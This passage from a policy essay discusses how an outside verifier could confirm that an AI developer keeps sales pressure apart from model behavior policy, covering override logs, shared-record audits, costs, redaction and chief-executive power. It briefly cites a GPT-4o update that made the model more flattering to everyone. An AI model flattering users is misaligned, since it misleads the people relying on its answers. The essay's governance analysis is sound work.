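| Shared chief executive | Signed reason for each override, with interviews | How often the chief executive overrules the team, and why | Proposals the team dropped because it expected to lose | Number of overrides, with short reasons |

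Recent events at OpenAI illustrate the row on deadlines. Duball describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster testing and that staff concerns about security went unheeded months before the Hugging Face break-in. A verifier who had read those emails would know whom to ask about the reason for the hurry, though the emails don't prove that it was revenue.

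No tool in the table is best suited to a change that makes the model more flattering to everyone, as the GPT-4o update did. To check such a change, the verifier would need an examiner's access to records and staff, and even then it might not be able to tell whether the decision-makers saw favorable user data as evidence of quality or of growth.

A clean report should also expire when the facts behind it change, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit conclusions. For this developer, a new head of behavior policy, a new bonus plan or a new way of choosing reward signals should each require a new review. The verifier could review reporting lines and pay once a year but would need to review each launch individually.

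### Two clean reports from the same records

A developer might offer two clean reports, one from an accounting firm and one from an AI evaluator. If the firm and the evaluator relied on the same approval forms, a false form would mislead both.

The strict verifier in the earlier example passed 95% of developers that separate the functions and 40% of those that don't. Suppose that 30 of those 40 percentage points come from gaps in the developers' records that would mislead any verifier, and the other 10 from the verifier's own mistakes. Two verifiers using the same records would both pass about 31% of the developers without separation, compared with 16% for two verifiers whose errors were unrelated.

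In an invented example, an outsider starts out 50% confident that the functions are separate, and one clean report raises that to about 70%. A second report based on the same records raises it to only 74%, while an independent one would raise it to 85%. The example shows why it's better to pay for a different kind of evidence than for another firm to read the same files. Matched requests from ordinary accounts and interviews with former employees don't depend on the approval forms, so a false form would not affect them.

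### Objections to the design

**Cost.** A check with level 3 access might cost several million dollars a year. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, or about $200 million a year, and a $5 million check would equal 2.5% of that. Cost is therefore a weak objection for the largest developers. Delays and staff time are a stronger objection, especially since companies with monitors became less innovative in the study by Gallo and colleagues. The verifier could limit delays by doing most of its work after launches and having no power to hold them up. A small developer could publish its claims and have a verifier read its exception files every two years.

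**Trade secrets.** A developer has good reason to hide its reward weights and customers' contract terms, and METR's experience shows how much a company may redact. Redaction should be less of an obstacle in a study of sales influence, where the important evidence is mostly names, dates and targets, than in a study of research methods, where the evidence is the secret material. The verifier could read technical material on the company's premises and leave it out of the public version, along with details that would identify a customer. Someone other than the company should settle disputes over redactions, and the verifier should always be free to disclose that something important was removed.

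Rules for auditors don't prevent box-ticking. Gujarat already had certified auditors, a limit on how many plants each team could audit, compulsory rotation after three years and the threat of losing certification, yet its audits were still unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. The best defense is for the verifier to choose which decisions it examines, change its questions from year to year, and have its own work re-checked. It should also report how many decisions really tested the separation between sales and behavior policy.

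**Auditors are scarce.** Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluation of leading models, and many of the experts own shares in the developers. The White House accord has now given six companies the same deadline for hiring auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her own firm sells AI assessments, but the question is fair when demand is rising this fast. Most of this check, though, is ordinary investigative work. Former bank examiners, forensic accountants and employment lawyers know how to read bonus plans and emails, and they could hire the few engineers they need as subcontractors.

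**Loss of customer knowledge** is the most practical worry. If every conversation with sales is logged, staff may stop passing on what customers need, and the rules will get worse. The restrictions should therefore cover only information about what a customer is worth. The verifier can check for harm by tracking how long a reported problem takes to reach the team that writes the rules and how often the model refuses reasonable requests. If either gets worse after the separation begins, the developer has a good case for loosening it. Some delay is probably unavoidable, because a written request loses context that a phone call would provide.

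**The design can't fully constrain a chief executive who can overrule everyone.** The signed record would show each override, and the verifier would send it to the board and to whoever appointed the verifier. But a founder who controls the board may not care what it thinks. A chief executive can also avoid overrides by appointing a head of behavior policy who never objects. The verifier should therefore examine how the company chose that person and interview anyone who leaves the job. A regulator or court with power over the company could act on the verifier's findings. Without one, the design would make the chief executive's influence visible but could not prevent it.
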